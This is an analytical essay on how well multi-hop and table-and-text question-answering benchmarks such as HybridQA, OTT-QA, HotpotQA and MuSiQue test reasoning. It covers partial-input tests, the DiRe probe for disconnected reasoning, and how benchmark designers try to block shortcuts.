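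Park and colleagues don't always count in links, which they call "edges". They say a star with three branches and a chain with three nested levels each have four edges, but each has three links and four queries, so they seem to have counted queries instead. This would also explain why they say SPARTA has chains of more than three hops, although its deepest questions have only three nested levels.

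Counting links shows that the typical SPARTA question isn't deeper than the typical HybridQA question. If HybridQA's type III questions all work like the Rio question, at least 35.1% of the benchmark has a depth of 2. In SPARTA, 27.3% of the questions have a depth of 2 or 3, and 45.5% have no nested query. SPARTA's deepest questions do go further than HybridQA's, with 9.1% of its questions at depth 3.

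The differences in branching and aggregation are much larger. In SPARTA, 27.3% of questions have two or more branches, compared with 3.9% in HybridQA, or 21.2% if type IV questions are included. Half of SPARTA's questions use aggregation and 15.3% use grouping, while only 1.2% of HybridQA's answers are computed. SPARTA's aggregation figure includes maximums and minimums, while HybridQA's figure leaves out superlatives, so the true gap in aggregation is smaller than these numbers suggest. The gap is still the critics' best evidence that the older questions are narrow. Their claim that the questions are shallow is weaker, because measured depth depends on the unit used.

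### How often people ask such questions

A benchmark with few counting questions is a poor sample only if the questions it is meant to represent include many. Park and colleagues say that aggregation and grouping are common in real questions, but they don't cite a source. The most relevant evidence comes from records of the queries people run on databases.

*Towards Practical Differential Privacy for SQL Queries* (2017) reports that about a third of real queries returned only aggregated values. The share that used any aggregation may be higher, since a query can aggregate in an inner step and then return ordinary rows. Counts made up 51% of the aggregation functions, sums 29%, averages 8%, maximums 6% and minimums 5%. HybridQA's rules allowed maximums and minimums, the two rarest of these functions, in the form of superlatives, but nearly excluded counts and sums, which together made up 80%.

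Some users also write very complex queries. The *SkyServer Traffic Report*, which covers the first five years of a public astronomy database, describes complex joins of several tables as common and gives an eight-way join as a typical example. It also mentions queries nested seven deep, much deeper than any in SPARTA, but then notes the exceptional skill of some users, so nesting that deep may be unusual. *BEAVER* (2024), a benchmark for turning questions into SQL, takes its queries from the logs of private companies. They are much longer than the queries in earlier SQL benchmarks, although length can come from complicated databases as well as complicated questions.

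All three sources describe people who already work with databases, who probably aggregate data more often than people looking up a fact on Wikipedia. Real search queries would better show what ordinary users ask. Chen and colleagues admit that OTT-QA's questions are less natural than those in Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, but they don't report how many of those queries require counting or several branches.

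HybridQA's mix of questions may therefore be adequate to support a claim that a system can look up facts in Wikipedia tables and the linked articles, but it is clearly inadequate for a claim about the questions that analysts ask. A system that cannot aggregate would lose about 2 points on HybridQA's test set but would fail at least a third of the queries in the 2017 study.

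## Questions that part of the evidence can answer

A question's structure reflects the steps its writer had in mind. Under Premise 2, a system has to take those steps to reach the right answer. Researchers check this with a partial-input test. They remove the table, the text or a single passage, ask the same questions, and count how many the system still gets right.

If a system answers the Rio question correctly even once without the flag-bearer table, the question doesn't need the table, unless the system guessed the date or already knew it. A system is unlikely to guess a full birth date, but it can easily guess correctly when a question has only two plausible answers. Testers can estimate how much guessing and memory contribute by also asking the questions with no evidence.

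A system's failure to answer a question without the table proves much less than a success would. The question may need the table, or the system may be bad at finding facts in biographies, in which case a better one would succeed. A partial-input score, minus lucky guesses and remembered answers, is therefore a minimum for the share of questions that don't need the missing evidence, and a weak system will produce a low minimum on any benchmark.

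### HybridQA with one source

Chen and colleagues wanted HybridQA questions for which "lack of either form would render the question unanswerable". Graduate students checked for "fake" hybrid questions, such as the one about the Burmese runner. Chen and colleagues also used a word-matching filter, which works only if a question and its answer passage share enough words. A question that paraphrases a biography could pass the filter without needing the table. Chen and colleagues describe no similar filter for questions that the table alone can answer.

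They then built two systems that each used only one source. The table-only system used the language model BERT to turn each question into a simple database query. The passage-only system searched the passages linked from the table, joined the five best matches, cut the result to 512 tokens (words or parts of words), and picked out an answer. The table gives the exact-match scores on the test set for both systems and for HYBRIDER, which used both sources.

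| Evidence used | Answer in a table cell | Answer in a passage | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table only | 14.2 | 2.6 | 8.3 |
| Passages only | 8.9 | 25.5 | 19.1 |
| Both (HYBRIDER) | 56.2 | 37.5 | 43.8 |

Chen and colleagues write that this gap "strongly supports the necessity" of using both sources. But the passage-only system answered almost a fifth of the questions correctly, and apart from some lucky guesses, those questions don't need the table's contents. On questions whose answer is in a passage, which make up 59% of the test set, the passage-only system scored about two thirds as high as HYBRIDER.

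The rest of the gap is hard to interpret because the systems differed in more than their evidence. HYBRIDER used the table to choose one cell and then read the passage linked from it. The passage-only system had to use a simple search to find the right passage among an average of 44. A system that read all the passages at once, as current language models can, might have scored much higher.

Later results make this more likely. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Row, Multi-Span Distant Supervision For Table+Text Question Answering*, reached 64.3 EM on the same test questions with both sources, 20.5 points more than HYBRIDER. So HYBRIDER missed many answers that the evidence contained, and the single-source systems of the same year probably did too. They reprint the 2020 single-source scores beside their own, but the difference between 64.3 and 19.1 reflects a year's progress in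 system design as well as the addition of the table.

In another way, the 19.1 may be too high. The passage-only system did not see the table's contents, but it searched only passages linked from the correct table, and those links had already narrowed Wikipedia down to a few dozen passages.

### OTT-QA with one source

Chen and colleagues also checked their sample of 100 OTT-QA questions by hand for other ways to reach the answer. A reader could answer 9% of the questions from one passage, 18% from two passages and 4% from two tables. If these groups don't overlap, 31% of the questions don't require combining a table with text (again give or take about 9 points).

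They also limited their best system's search to one kind of source. It scored 4.4 EM with tables only, 8.8 with text only and 27.2 with both. The same component read the evidence in all three cases, so this comparison is fairer than HybridQA's. The search method still complicates it, because the full system searched for ready-made bundles, each containing part of a table and some related passages. When it searched tables and passages separately, in several rounds, it scored only 16.9. Up to 10.3 points of the 18.4-point gap between text only and both may therefore come from the bundles rather than from access to tables.

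A text-only system can score low even when text alone is enough to answer many of the questions. By the hand count, text was enough for 27% of the questions, but the text-only system got only 8.8% right. The full system, which had both sources, answered only 27.2% of all questions correctly. If the text-only system had the same success rate on the questions that text can answer, and failed all the others, it would score 0.27 × 27.2% = 7.3%. So a score of 8.8% is about what one would expect if more than a quarter of the questions didn't need a table.

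### Right answers from the wrong row

Scoring programs compare strings, so they can mark an answer correct even if it was reached the wrong way. Kumar and colleagues searched HybridQA's training tables and their linked passages for the recorded answers. For about 40% of the questions, the answer text appeared in more than one row, counting each row's linked passages, and in some cases it appeared in 19 rows.

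One example is the question "What was the mascot of the college of Ryan Quigley?" The table gives his college as Boston College, and a linked passage about its football team supplies the answer, Eagles. But Quigley's biography also lists the professional teams he later played for, including the Philadelphia Eagles. A system that copies "Eagles" from that list gets full marks, even though it has used the name of a professional team instead of finding the college's mascot.

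An extra match isn't always a shortcut, because a year such as 2018 can appear in several rows by coincidence, and a system may still need the intended steps to pick it over other years. The 40% figure measures how often a correct answer leaves its source row uncertain, not how often systems use the wrong row.

The extra matches do reduce accuracy when systems are trained on them. HybridQA records each answer but not the row it came from, so developers must infer the row from the matches. When Kumar and colleagues trained one version of their answer extractor on every matching row, the system scored 58.1 EM on the test set. It scored 63.4 when they kept only the row that another part of the system rated most likely, although this left about a third of the training examples.

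### HotpotQA, the text-only precedent

Researchers have run much more thorough partial-input tests on HotpotQA, a benchmark of about 113,000 questions based on Wikipedia paragraphs. Each question is meant to require two paragraphs. In the standard setting, a system receives those two and eight distractors, which are other paragraphs retrieved by a word-matching search for their similarity to the question.

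*Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) discusses a question that asks for the former name of the animal a certain nature reserve protects. A reader is meant to learn from one paragraph that the animal is the bonobo, and from another that its former name was "pygmy chimpanzee". But only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so a reader can find the answer without knowing which animal the reserve protects.

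To see how common such questions are, they trained BERT to read one paragraph at a time. For each paragraph, the model proposed an answer and estimated how likely it was that the paragraph contained none. The system returned the answer from the paragraph it rated most likely to contain one. It could not use a fact from one paragraph to interpret another, yet it scored 67.1 F1 on the validation questions. The best system on the public leaderboard scored 69.8 on the hidden test questions.

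Min and colleagues also cut each question to five words, starting from the question word, so the one about the bonobo became "What is the former name". The model's score fell only to 52.1 F1. The model could often find the answer without the rest of the question, just by looking for the right type of thing.

They also tested people, who are less likely than a weak model to miss an answer that the remaining evidence contains. Graduate students in language processing answered 200 bridge questions, in which a fact from one paragraph leads to a second paragraph. One group saw all ten paragraphs and scored 87.4 F1. Another saw nine, without the paragraph that was supposed to lead to the answer, and scored 82.1.

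Finally, Min and colleagues sorted 100 bridge questions by hand. The examples below are reworded.

| What a reader needs | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Both paragraphs | In which city is the university where Ralph Hefferline taught psychology? | 27 |
| One paragraph, because the distractors are weak | What government position did the actress who played Corliss Archer hold? | 35 |
| One paragraph, because part of the question is redundant | Which industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures? | 26 |
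| One paragraph, because the question has only one step | When did Poison release the album "Shut Up, Make Love"? | 8 |

The other four questions had wrong or ambiguous answers. In the second example, only one actress in the ten paragraphs had held a government position. Adding paragraphs about other actresses who had held one could fix that question, but a similar change wouldn't fix the third, because Kaiser Ventures had only one founder and the description of him isn't needed to identify him.

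The human scores don't fit this count very well. If 27% of bridge questions need both paragraphs, people who lack one should lose about 24 points, but they lost only 5. The two samples were small and contained different questions, which may explain some of the difference. People may also have known some of the missing facts, or guessed correctly between two or three plausible answers. A partial-input score can therefore be higher than the share of questions that the remaining evidence can answer.

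HotpotQA's comparison questions, such as which of two writers was born first, were much harder to answer from one paragraph than its bridge questions. Min and colleagues used rules to sort the comparison questions and found that 45% needed both paragraphs, 36% might need both and 17% needed only one. On the first two groups, the one-paragraph model scored 54 and 56 F1, which is close to chance because most of these questions have two possible answers.

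### Harder distractors

Since weak distractors explained 35 of the 100 bridge questions, Min and colleagues looked for stronger ones. For each question, they collected 50 similar paragraphs and kept the eight that their one-paragraph model ranked highest. The model's score dropped from 67.1 to 46.8 F1, which could suggest that the questions now required both paragraphs.

But when they chose distractors for the training questions in the same way and retrained the model, its score rose to 60.1, even though it still read one paragraph at a time. They then restricted the distractors to the same type of subject as the needed paragraphs, such as people. The original model scored 40.7, and a retrained one scored 58.4. In both experiments, retraining recovered about two thirds of the loss, so most of the drop came from unfamiliar distractors and not from a new need to combine facts.

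Adding many more distractors helped somewhat. With 500 paragraphs from a search, plus the two needed ones, the one-paragraph model scored 53.1 F1. Without those two added, it scored 39.1, because the search often failed to find them. So in a retrieval setting, a system limited to one paragraph or one source can score badly just because its search is poor. OTT-QA's text-only score has the same weakness.

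Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, reached a similar conclusion with a different test. Their models scored each sentence separately and had to pick one that contained the answer. The better model succeeded on 57.2% of HotpotQA questions and 66.1% of questions in WikiHop, another multi-hop benchmark, compared with 5.4% and 6.5% for random choice. These figures probably overestimate how many questions a single sentence can answer, because finding the sentence is easier than finding the answer in it. Chen and Durrett advise running such a test while building a multi-hop benchmark.

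### What carries over to tables

The problem of redundant facts carries over most directly from HotpotQA to HybridQA and OTT-QA. All three draw on Wikipedia, and the hand count for OTT-QA confirms that Wikipedia often contains a second route to the answer. Crowd workers also wrote the questions for all three, and a worker who adds a detail to make a question sound complex can easily give the answer away.

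Weak distractors are probably less of a problem in table-and-text benchmarks than in HotpotQA, where distractors often concern a different type of thing from the answer. The rows of a table usually describe things of the same type. Every name in the flag-bearer table belongs to an athlete, so "When was the flag bearer born?" doesn't point to any one biography. The other rows therefore resemble the type-matched distractors that Min and colleagues built. The retrained model still came within 9 points of its original score on those, so similar rows don't guarantee that a question needs the table. A question can still be answered without the table if it includes a detail that fits only one row, like the Burmese runner's sport.

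HybridQA also has few questions of the kind that was hardest to answer by shortcut in HotpotQA. Only 3.9% of its questions are comparisons or superlatives over parallel chains. Adding counting questions would make the benchmark harder for systems that read one passage at a time, but some of those questions could be answered from the table alone.

HotpotQA's percentages can't be applied directly to table-and-text benchmarks. The 27 in 100 figure is for bridge questions with a particular set of distractors, and no one has repeated the full procedure on HybridQA. The tests also measure different things. Withholding one of two paragraphs tests whether a question needs two steps, while removing the table tests whether it needs two kinds of source. The 18% of OTT-QA questions that can be answered from two passages may still be good tests of multi-hop reasoning, though they aren't cross-modal.

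### Tests with current models

Nobody seems to have published table-only and text-only scores on HybridQA or OTT-QA for a language model from 2025 or 2026. *Hybrid Graphs for Table-and-Text based Question Answering using LLMs* (Agarwal, S and Devaguptapu, 2025) introduces ODYSSEY and compares it with giving a model the question alone, the full table and text, or summarized evidence. These comparisons can show whether the evidence helps, but not whether the questions require both sources. *N2N-GQA* (Sharafath, Annamalai and colleagues, 2026) reports 48.8 EM on 500 OTT-QA questions for a system that wasn't trained on the benchmark. It compares several ways of searching and organizing the evidence, but every version could use both tables and text.

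Some newer benchmarks are designed to require both sources. *CIPHER* (Roy Chowdhury, Roy Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) has 3,427 questions about police reports, consumer complaints and hospital notes. Each question has at least one condition that depends on a structured field, such as a date, and one that depends on free text. This rule is useful, but the question about the Burmese runner would also satisfy it, because the year of the Games is in the table and the runner's sport is in his biography. That question can still be answered without the year. *VT-Bench* (2026), which combines images with tables, labels its questions by the evidence they require, but these labels can be wrong if the labeler misses a shortcut.

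*Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) describes a stricter check for multiple-choice questions about images. People see either the question and answer options without the image, or the image and options without the question. If each view on its own is enough to pick the right answer, the item counts as redundant. In one example, the wording of the question points to a horse, and a horse is also the option that best matches the image. The two clues are different but lead to the same answer, so an auditor who looks only for the same fact in both sources, as Park and colleagues do with their "redundant modality" category, would miss this redundancy.

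The closest recent test that withholds evidence from a model is in *DocHop-QA* (2025), a benchmark of questions over collections of documents. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model that reads text and images, kept almost 90% of its score when given only the extracted text and a little over 60% when given only the page images. The paper takes the drop with text alone as evidence that visual information contributes. It probably does, but most of the model's score didn't depend on it.

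In the same experiment, the model scored higher with only the relevant snippets of text than with the full text and images (35.4 against 29.7 on one measure). Removing evidence can take away a fact the model needs, but it can also remove distractions. Similarly, when Roy Chowdhury and colleagues replaced masked details in their records with plausible substitutes, some systems did better and others did worse. If removing a table makes a model fail 20 questions it had answered correctly but lets it answer 15 it had missed, the number of correct answers falls by only 5. Testers should therefore compare results question by question.

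Current models may also answer when they should notice that something is missing. *NeoQA* (2025) tests models on invented news events and lets them choose "Unanswerable". When it withheld only the fact linking the two steps of a question, the models' most common error was to choose the answer that would have been right with the full evidence. All but the weakest model were more likely to do this on questions they had answered correctly with the link included. A current model given HybridQA's passages without the table would probably score well above 19.1, partly because it reads better than BERT and partly because it would often answer without the missing link.

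## Testing whether the steps of an answer are connected

A system can find every fact that a question needs and still not combine them. *Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a question that asks which country gained independence when the cold war started. One paragraph says the cold war started in 1947, and another says India became independent in 1947. A careful reader takes the year from the first paragraph and uses it to pick out the second. But a system can look for any paragraph about a country gaining independence and, separately, any paragraph about the cold war. If the evidence contains only one of each, the system gives the right answer and cites the right paragraphs without comparing the dates.

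A system can answer a multi-hop question without using one supporting fact to find or interpret another. Trivedi and colleagues call this disconnected reasoning, and their DiRe probe estimates how much of a system's score could come from it.

### The DiRe probe

The probe needs a benchmark whose creators have marked the supporting facts for each question. For the cold-war question, it works like this:

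1. Remove the cold-war paragraph, ask the question, and record the system's answer and its confidence.
2. Restore that paragraph, remove the one about India, and ask again.
3. Keep the more confident answer and score it.

Suppose the system answers "India" with confidence 0.8 when the cold-war paragraph is missing, and "Korea" with confidence 0.3 when the India paragraph is missing (these figures are invented). The probe keeps the more confident answer, "India", which is correct even though the system never saw both facts together and so can't have connected them. If the system had needed the year to be sure of India, its confidence in that answer might have been only 0.2, and the probe would have kept "Korea", which is wrong.

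Three facts can be divided into two groups in three ways, four facts in seven, and n facts in 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1. The probe tries every split and keeps the best score, because a system may connect two facts properly while ignoring the third. For each question, it then compares this score with the system's ordinary score and counts the lower of the two as disconnected, so a lucky answer on the probe doesn't count if the system missed the question when it had all the evidence.

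Trivedi and colleagues applied the probe to XLNet, a 2019 language model that scored 71.9 F1 on HotpotQA. Disconnected reasoning could account for 54.4 of those points, and they attribute the other 17.5 to connecting facts. A much simpler, older system scored 60.2 but got about as many points from connecting facts, so most of XLNet's gain over it came from something other than multi-hop reasoning.

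As with any partial-input test, the 54.4 points don't show how XLNet worked, since a system that guesses "India" without the year might still use the year when given it. But a system could earn those points without connecting the steps, so they are not evidence that it can connect them.

Removing paragraphs also creates inputs unlike the system's training data, which might lower its score on the probe and make connected reasoning look more common than it is. To check this, the team briefly retrained the systems on 1% and then 5% of the probe's questions, and the results hardly changed. They also tested a version of XLNet that reads one paragraph at a time and so cannot connect facts from different paragraphs. It scored almost the same on the probe as on the original questions, as it should if the probe works.

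Facts learned in training cause an error in the opposite direction. A model that has learned that the cold war began in 1947 can use that date to choose India even when the paragraph is missing. It has connected two facts, but the probe counts its answer as disconnected. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which matters more for current models because they have learned more facts.

### Questions with a fact missing

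The same team proposed a way to lower the scores that systems can get through disconnected reasoning. They turned each two-fact question into three versions: one with both facts and two with one fact's paragraph removed (in the example, the cold-war paragraph or the India paragraph). A system must judge whether each version contains enough evidence, and it gets credit for its answer only if all three judgments are correct. A system that always judges the evidence sufficient therefore scores 0. The team also removed one irrelevant paragraph from the version with both facts, so that a system can't identify it by its length.

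A system that looks for the two facts separately can easily fail this test. When the cold-war paragraph is missing, it may use a paragraph about a different war, which began in 1950. It could detect that this paragraph and the one about India don't fit together only by comparing the dates.

To measure the effect, Trivedi and colleagues trained XLNet on the probe itself so that it could learn the best disconnected strategy for each version of the benchmark. That strategy scored 59.8 F1 on the original HotpotQA questions and 40.7 when the test included versions with missing facts. The 19-point drop is in the score a system can get without connecting facts, not in XLNet's ordinary score, and 40.7 is still high for a strategy that doesn't connect facts.

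The method assumes that the incomplete versions are unanswerable. Crowd workers checked 115 of the other paragraphs and found only two that could replace a missing fact.

### Why adding hops can favor a shortcut

Critics of HybridQA and OTT-QA want questions with more steps. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) argue in *MuSiQue*, which introduced the benchmark of that name, that adding steps isn't enough by itself.

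Suppose a system gets each step right with probability p, and its successes on different steps are independent. If it works through all k steps of a question, it succeeds with probability of at most pᵏ. Another system skips to the last step and looks for anything that fits, as in the search for a country gaining independence. It succeeds with some probability r, however many steps come before. With p = 0.9 and r = 0.7, the results are:

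| Steps in the question | All steps (0.9ᵏ) | Last step only |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 70% |
| 3 | 73% | 70% |
| 4 | 66% | 70% |
| 5 | 59% | 70% |

On questions with four or more steps, the system that uses the shortcut scores higher than the one that reasons, because adding steps makes the questions harder only for the system that reasons. The benchmark therefore ranks the two systems in the wrong order. At these rates, the reasoning system would score higher on four-step questions only if the shortcut succeeded less than 66% of the time.

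In the example, this reversal wouldn't occur on OTT-QA because its questions are short enough. The system that takes every step would average about 80% on the benchmark's mix of one to three hops. But a shortcut that worked 85% of the time would still beat it.

The benchmark 2WikiMultiHopQA shows that systems can answer questions built from several steps without following every step. Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, generated its 192,606 questions by filling templates with linked facts from Wikidata, a public database. For example, they combined the facts that Summit Entertainment distributed the film *La La Land* and that Bernd Eichinger founded that company to ask who founded the film's distributor. If only one paragraph mentions a founder, a system can answer without identifying the distributor.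 A model designed for single-hop questions solved 154,878 of the questions (80%). Ho and colleagues put all of these in the training set and drew the test questions from the rest.

### How MuSiQue tries to block the shortcut

Trivedi and colleagues built MuSiQue from single-step questions in five existing datasets. They looked for pairs in which the answer to one question is a name that appears in the other. For example, the answer to "Who was the first President of Namibia?" is Sam Nujoma, so it can be joined to "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" to make "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?"

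They then tested whether the questions in each pair were connected. They blanked out the name in the later question, leaving "Who succeeded ___?", and gave it to trained reading models along with the right paragraph and nine similar ones. If the models could still find the answer, the later question didn't depend on the earlier one, and the team dropped it. They also dropped opening questions that the models could answer without any paragraphs. Only 26.5% of the later questions and 74.5% of the opening ones were kept.

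A HotpotQA question that asks which satirical novel the writer of *Armageddon in Retrospect* is best known for would have failed this test. The paragraphs mention only one person best known for a satirical novel, so a system can find the novel without learning that the writer is Kurt Vonnegut.

The team linked the surviving pairs into questions of two to four steps with six shapes, three of them chains and three branched. One branched question asks when the people who captured Malakoff came to the region where Philipsburg is located. One branch identifies the people as the French. The other goes from Philipsburg to Saint Martin and then to the Caribbean. The final step is to find when the French came to the Caribbean. Crowd workers wrote the final wording of each question. Of the 24,814 questions, 68% have two steps and 8% have four.

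Each question comes with 20 paragraphs. The irrelevant ones are hard to spot because they come from the same pool as the paragraphs that answer other questions. The training and test questions share no single-step question, answer or supporting paragraph.

A second version of MuSiQue pairs every question with an unanswerable twin. To make each twin, the team chose one step at random and removed every paragraph containing that step's answer. As in the DiRe work, a system earns credit for its answer only if it correctly judges which of the pair is answerable. One team member judged 50 examples and agreed with the recorded label on 45. If those errors were independent, a careful person would judge both questions in a pair correctly only about 81% of the time, so a perfect score isn't a realistic target.

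### People, models and shortcuts on MuSiQue

Trivedi and colleagues compared MuSiQue with 2WikiMultiHopQA, training their systems on about 20,000 questions from each. All figures are F1.

| Who or what answered | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| People | 83.2 | 78.0 |
| Best system tested | 79.8 | 49.8 |
| System that reads one paragraph | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| System that sees the paragraphs but not the question | 50.1 | 3.4 |
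| Disconnected reasoning, by the DiRe probe | 63.4 | 37.8 |

On HotpotQA, the one-paragraph system scored 64.8 and disconnected reasoning scored 68.8, so MuSiQue roughly halves the scores from these shortcuts. Much of the improvement comes from the test with blanked-out names, since the one-paragraph system scored 59.2 on questions built without it. Adding the unanswerable twins is even more effective. With them, the one-paragraph system scored 2.3, while the best system scored 34.8.

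Shortcuts earn fewer points on MuSiQue than on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but so does reasoning. The DiRe figures come from a system that first selects paragraphs and then answers. With all the evidence, that design scored 79.5 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 47.3 on MuSiQue. Disconnected reasoning earned about 80% as much as the full system on both benchmarks, so these results don't show that reasoning accounts for a larger share of a system's points on MuSiQue.

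The scores by number of steps look much like the table for p and r. The best system, which splits each question into single steps and answers them in order, scored 57.9 on two-step questions, 47.9 on three-step questions and 28.1 on four-step questions. Another system, which answers the whole question at once, scored about 42 regardless of the number of steps. That was lower than the stepwise system on two- and three-step questions, but 14 points higher on four-step questions. A last-step shortcut would produce this pattern, though part of the stepwise system's decline came from splitting questions badly. Given the correct breakdown of each question, it scored 9.4 points higher overall.

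### Filters depend on the models used

The test with blanked-out names removes the shortcuts that particular models can find, but a stronger model may find others. Trivedi and colleagues estimated how many validation questions would pass if they repeated the test with models trained on the finished dataset. They found that 79.0% of the later questions passed, so about a fifth no longer met the standard.

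Filtering can also make a benchmark unfairly hard for models like the ones that did the filtering. The MuSiQue filters used transformers, the design behind almost all current language models, so the MuSiQue paper also tested an older kind of network. It scored only 13.6, so the filters hadn't just left questions that are easy for other designs. But this is a limited check, because the older network was also much weaker on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

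*Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, raises the same concern. The team extended two-step MuSiQue questions to four steps, at least one of them mathematical, and discarded any generated question that two or more of four small models answered correctly. One of those models, Qwen3-8B, later scored 25.7% on the multiple-choice test, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. If the test questions went through the same filter as the training questions, the filter partly explains that low score.

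### Asking about each step separately

Another way to check for reasoning is to ask about the steps one at a time. Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer...*, split each of 1,000 HotpotQA questions into two smaller questions and checked them all by hand. For example, one system correctly answered 1999 when asked in what year Guns N' Roses promoted a movie starring Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York detective. But when asked which movie this was, it answered *True Lies* instead of *End of Days*.

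Three leading systems of the time missed at least one part of 49.8% to 60.4% of the questions they answered correctly. Many of these misses were differences in wording, such as "City of Angles" for "City of Angles (film)". With more lenient matching, the range falls to about 38% to 49%.

Even the lower figures overstate the evidence for shortcuts. The systems sometimes failed on the second part, whose answer is the same as the answer to the whole question. A last-step shortcut can't explain that failure, since it depends on getting the last step right. The systems had trained on long questions, so the short ones may have confused them. A shortcut would produce a wrong first part and a right second part, a pattern that accounts for 22% to 25% of the correct answers with lenient matching.

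Current models often answer every part of a question correctly but get the whole question wrong. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes earlier research on this "compositionality gap". In Omanic, Gu and colleagues looked at questions for which a model had answered all four parts correctly. The models got about 60% of the whole questions right when they had to answer immediately, and about 82% when they could write out their reasoning first.

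With written reasoning, GPT-5.4 answered the four steps correctly 93.8%, 95.7%, 92.7% and 79.6% of the time. If it worked through every step and its errors were independent, it would get 66% of the whole questions right (0.938 × 0.957 × 0.927 × 0.796). It got 71%. Working through the steps, with some lucky guesses among the four options, would give about this score, so a shortcut isn't needed to explain the figures, though this doesn't prove the model worked through the steps.

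### Removing evidence from current models

Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) present the closest recent successor to the DiRe probe in *REALHOP*. They took questions a model had answered correctly, removed one supporting passage at a time, and measured how often the model then failed. If every step were necessary, the failure rate would be near 100%. The failure rate averaged 27.4% on MuSiQue, 17.0% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 16.6% on HotpotQA across DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max.

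On MuSiQue, the models averaged 87.4% with all the text. Removing a supporting passage lowered the average to 65.4%, but removing irrelevant text of similar length left it at 87.3%, so missing text alone does not explain the drop.

A last-step shortcut can't fully explain such low failure rates. A system that reads only the final passage would still fail when that passage is removed, which is one of two removals on a two-step question and one of four on a four-step question. Tao and colleagues studied a sample of 73 MuSiQue questions, 39 with two steps, 23 with three and 11 with four. A system using only the last passage would fail about 41% of the time on this sample, but the models' actual failure rate was 23.3%. The models must often have recovered the answer without the passage that was supposed to contain it, either from memory or from another passage.

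The team then rebuilt the questions to block these routes. They replaced real names with invented ones, split some facts into two statements that are useful only together, and added complete alternative chains of facts that lead to wrong answers. In their example, Evan Hale's son wrote *Winter Letters*, displayed at Harbor Museum, while his nephew wrote *Cedar Pages*, displayed at West Museum. A system that only looks for a museum finds two, so it must identify which author the question refers to.

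The table gives the average results for the 73 questions. The earlier models include GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1.

| Version of the questions | Accuracy, six earlier models | Accuracy, three current models | Failure rate after a removal, current models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.5% | 94.9% | 23.3% |
| Invented names, some facts split | 58.8% | 93.0% | 57.9% |
| Rival chains added as well | 19.5% | 82.8% | 91.3% |

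On the full set of 790 rebuilt questions, the failure rate was 94.4%, and the three current models answered between 68.5% and 83.5% correctly. This is good evidence that current models can connect facts when they have to. The original MuSiQue scores could not show this, because most correct answers stayed correct when a supporting passage was removed. The earlier models did far worse on the rebuilt questions, but Tao and colleagues warn that this drop doesn't prove the models had relied on shortcuts, because the rival chains also make the questions harder.

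The failure rate shows only whether an answer persists after a removal, not what the model did internally. The rebuilt questions are also artificial, because real documents rarely contain such carefully matched wrong answers.

### Shortcuts that people take

People use shortcuts too. In Min and colleagues' HotpotQA test, graduate students lost only about 5 points when the linking paragraph was missing. A reader who notices that the evidence mentions only one satirical novel has no reason to look up its author. It would be odd to say that a person or model that takes this shortcut can't reason.

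Despite this objection, a high score on questions with shortcuts doesn't show that a model can follow two steps. We know from other evidence that graduate students can, but for a model, the benchmark score is supposed to be the evidence. A fair test for either uses questions on which the shortcut fails, like the ones with rival museums.

### Recent results by number of hops

Scores usually fall as questions need more steps, but when a system has to search for its passages, much of the fall can come from the search. *Calibrated Fusion for Heterogeneous Graph-Vector Retrieval in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) reports that a standard search put 77.9% of the needed MuSiQue passages in its top five results for two-hop questions, 68.9% for three-hop questions and 46.2% for four-hop questions. A four-hop question needs four of the five places, so even small ranking errors push out a needed passage. *Diagnosing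 the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) examined all 6,404 steps of the MuSiQue development questions and found that for 50.9% of them, the retrieved passages lacked the needed fact.

Bänziger, Laguna and colleagues (2026), in *CONRAG*, gave systems the start and end of a MuSiQue chain and asked how the two were related. Every method recovered fewer links as chains got longer. The best one mentioned 71.2% of the intermediate names but stated only 29.5% of the recorded links. Both figures are minimums because the scoring accepts only the recorded chain, even though two things can be related in several ways.

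Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, trained small Qwen3.5 models on their own answers to MuSiQue questions, which they had produced one step at a time. Accuracy on four-hop questions rose even while the models trained only on two- and three-hop questions. The models may have learned to chain steps, but a shortcut that relies only on the last step would also carry over to longer questions, because its success doesn't depend on the number of steps. Removing one fact at a time would help distinguish these explanations.

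Some evidence suggests that models use every document. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) varied where the supporting documents appeared in a long input. When one of them was in a position that models read poorly, accuracy on three- and four-hop questions dropped toward the level seen when all of them were in such positions. This would be expected if each document mattered. But if the documents were in the order of the steps, the badly placed one was the last, which contains the answer, so a system that read only that document would be affected in the same way.

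### Table-text benchmarks

Nobody seems to have published a DiRe-style probe of HybridQA, OTT-QA or any other table-text benchmark. Trivedi and colleagues suggest that others could extend their methods to challenges such as HybridQA. *TTQA-RS* (2024) breaks HybridQA and OTT-QA questions into smaller ones to help a model answer them, not to check whether the model took the steps.

The closest test is one Tao and colleagues ran on FRAMES, a set of questions that draw on several Wikipedia articles. They turned relevant table rows into text and added them to the articles. On 81 questions, removing the evidence for one step made current models fail only 6.6% to 8.1% of the time. The result covers both questions that involve tables and questions that don't. The rest of each article stayed in place, so the models could sometimes find the same fact elsewhere.

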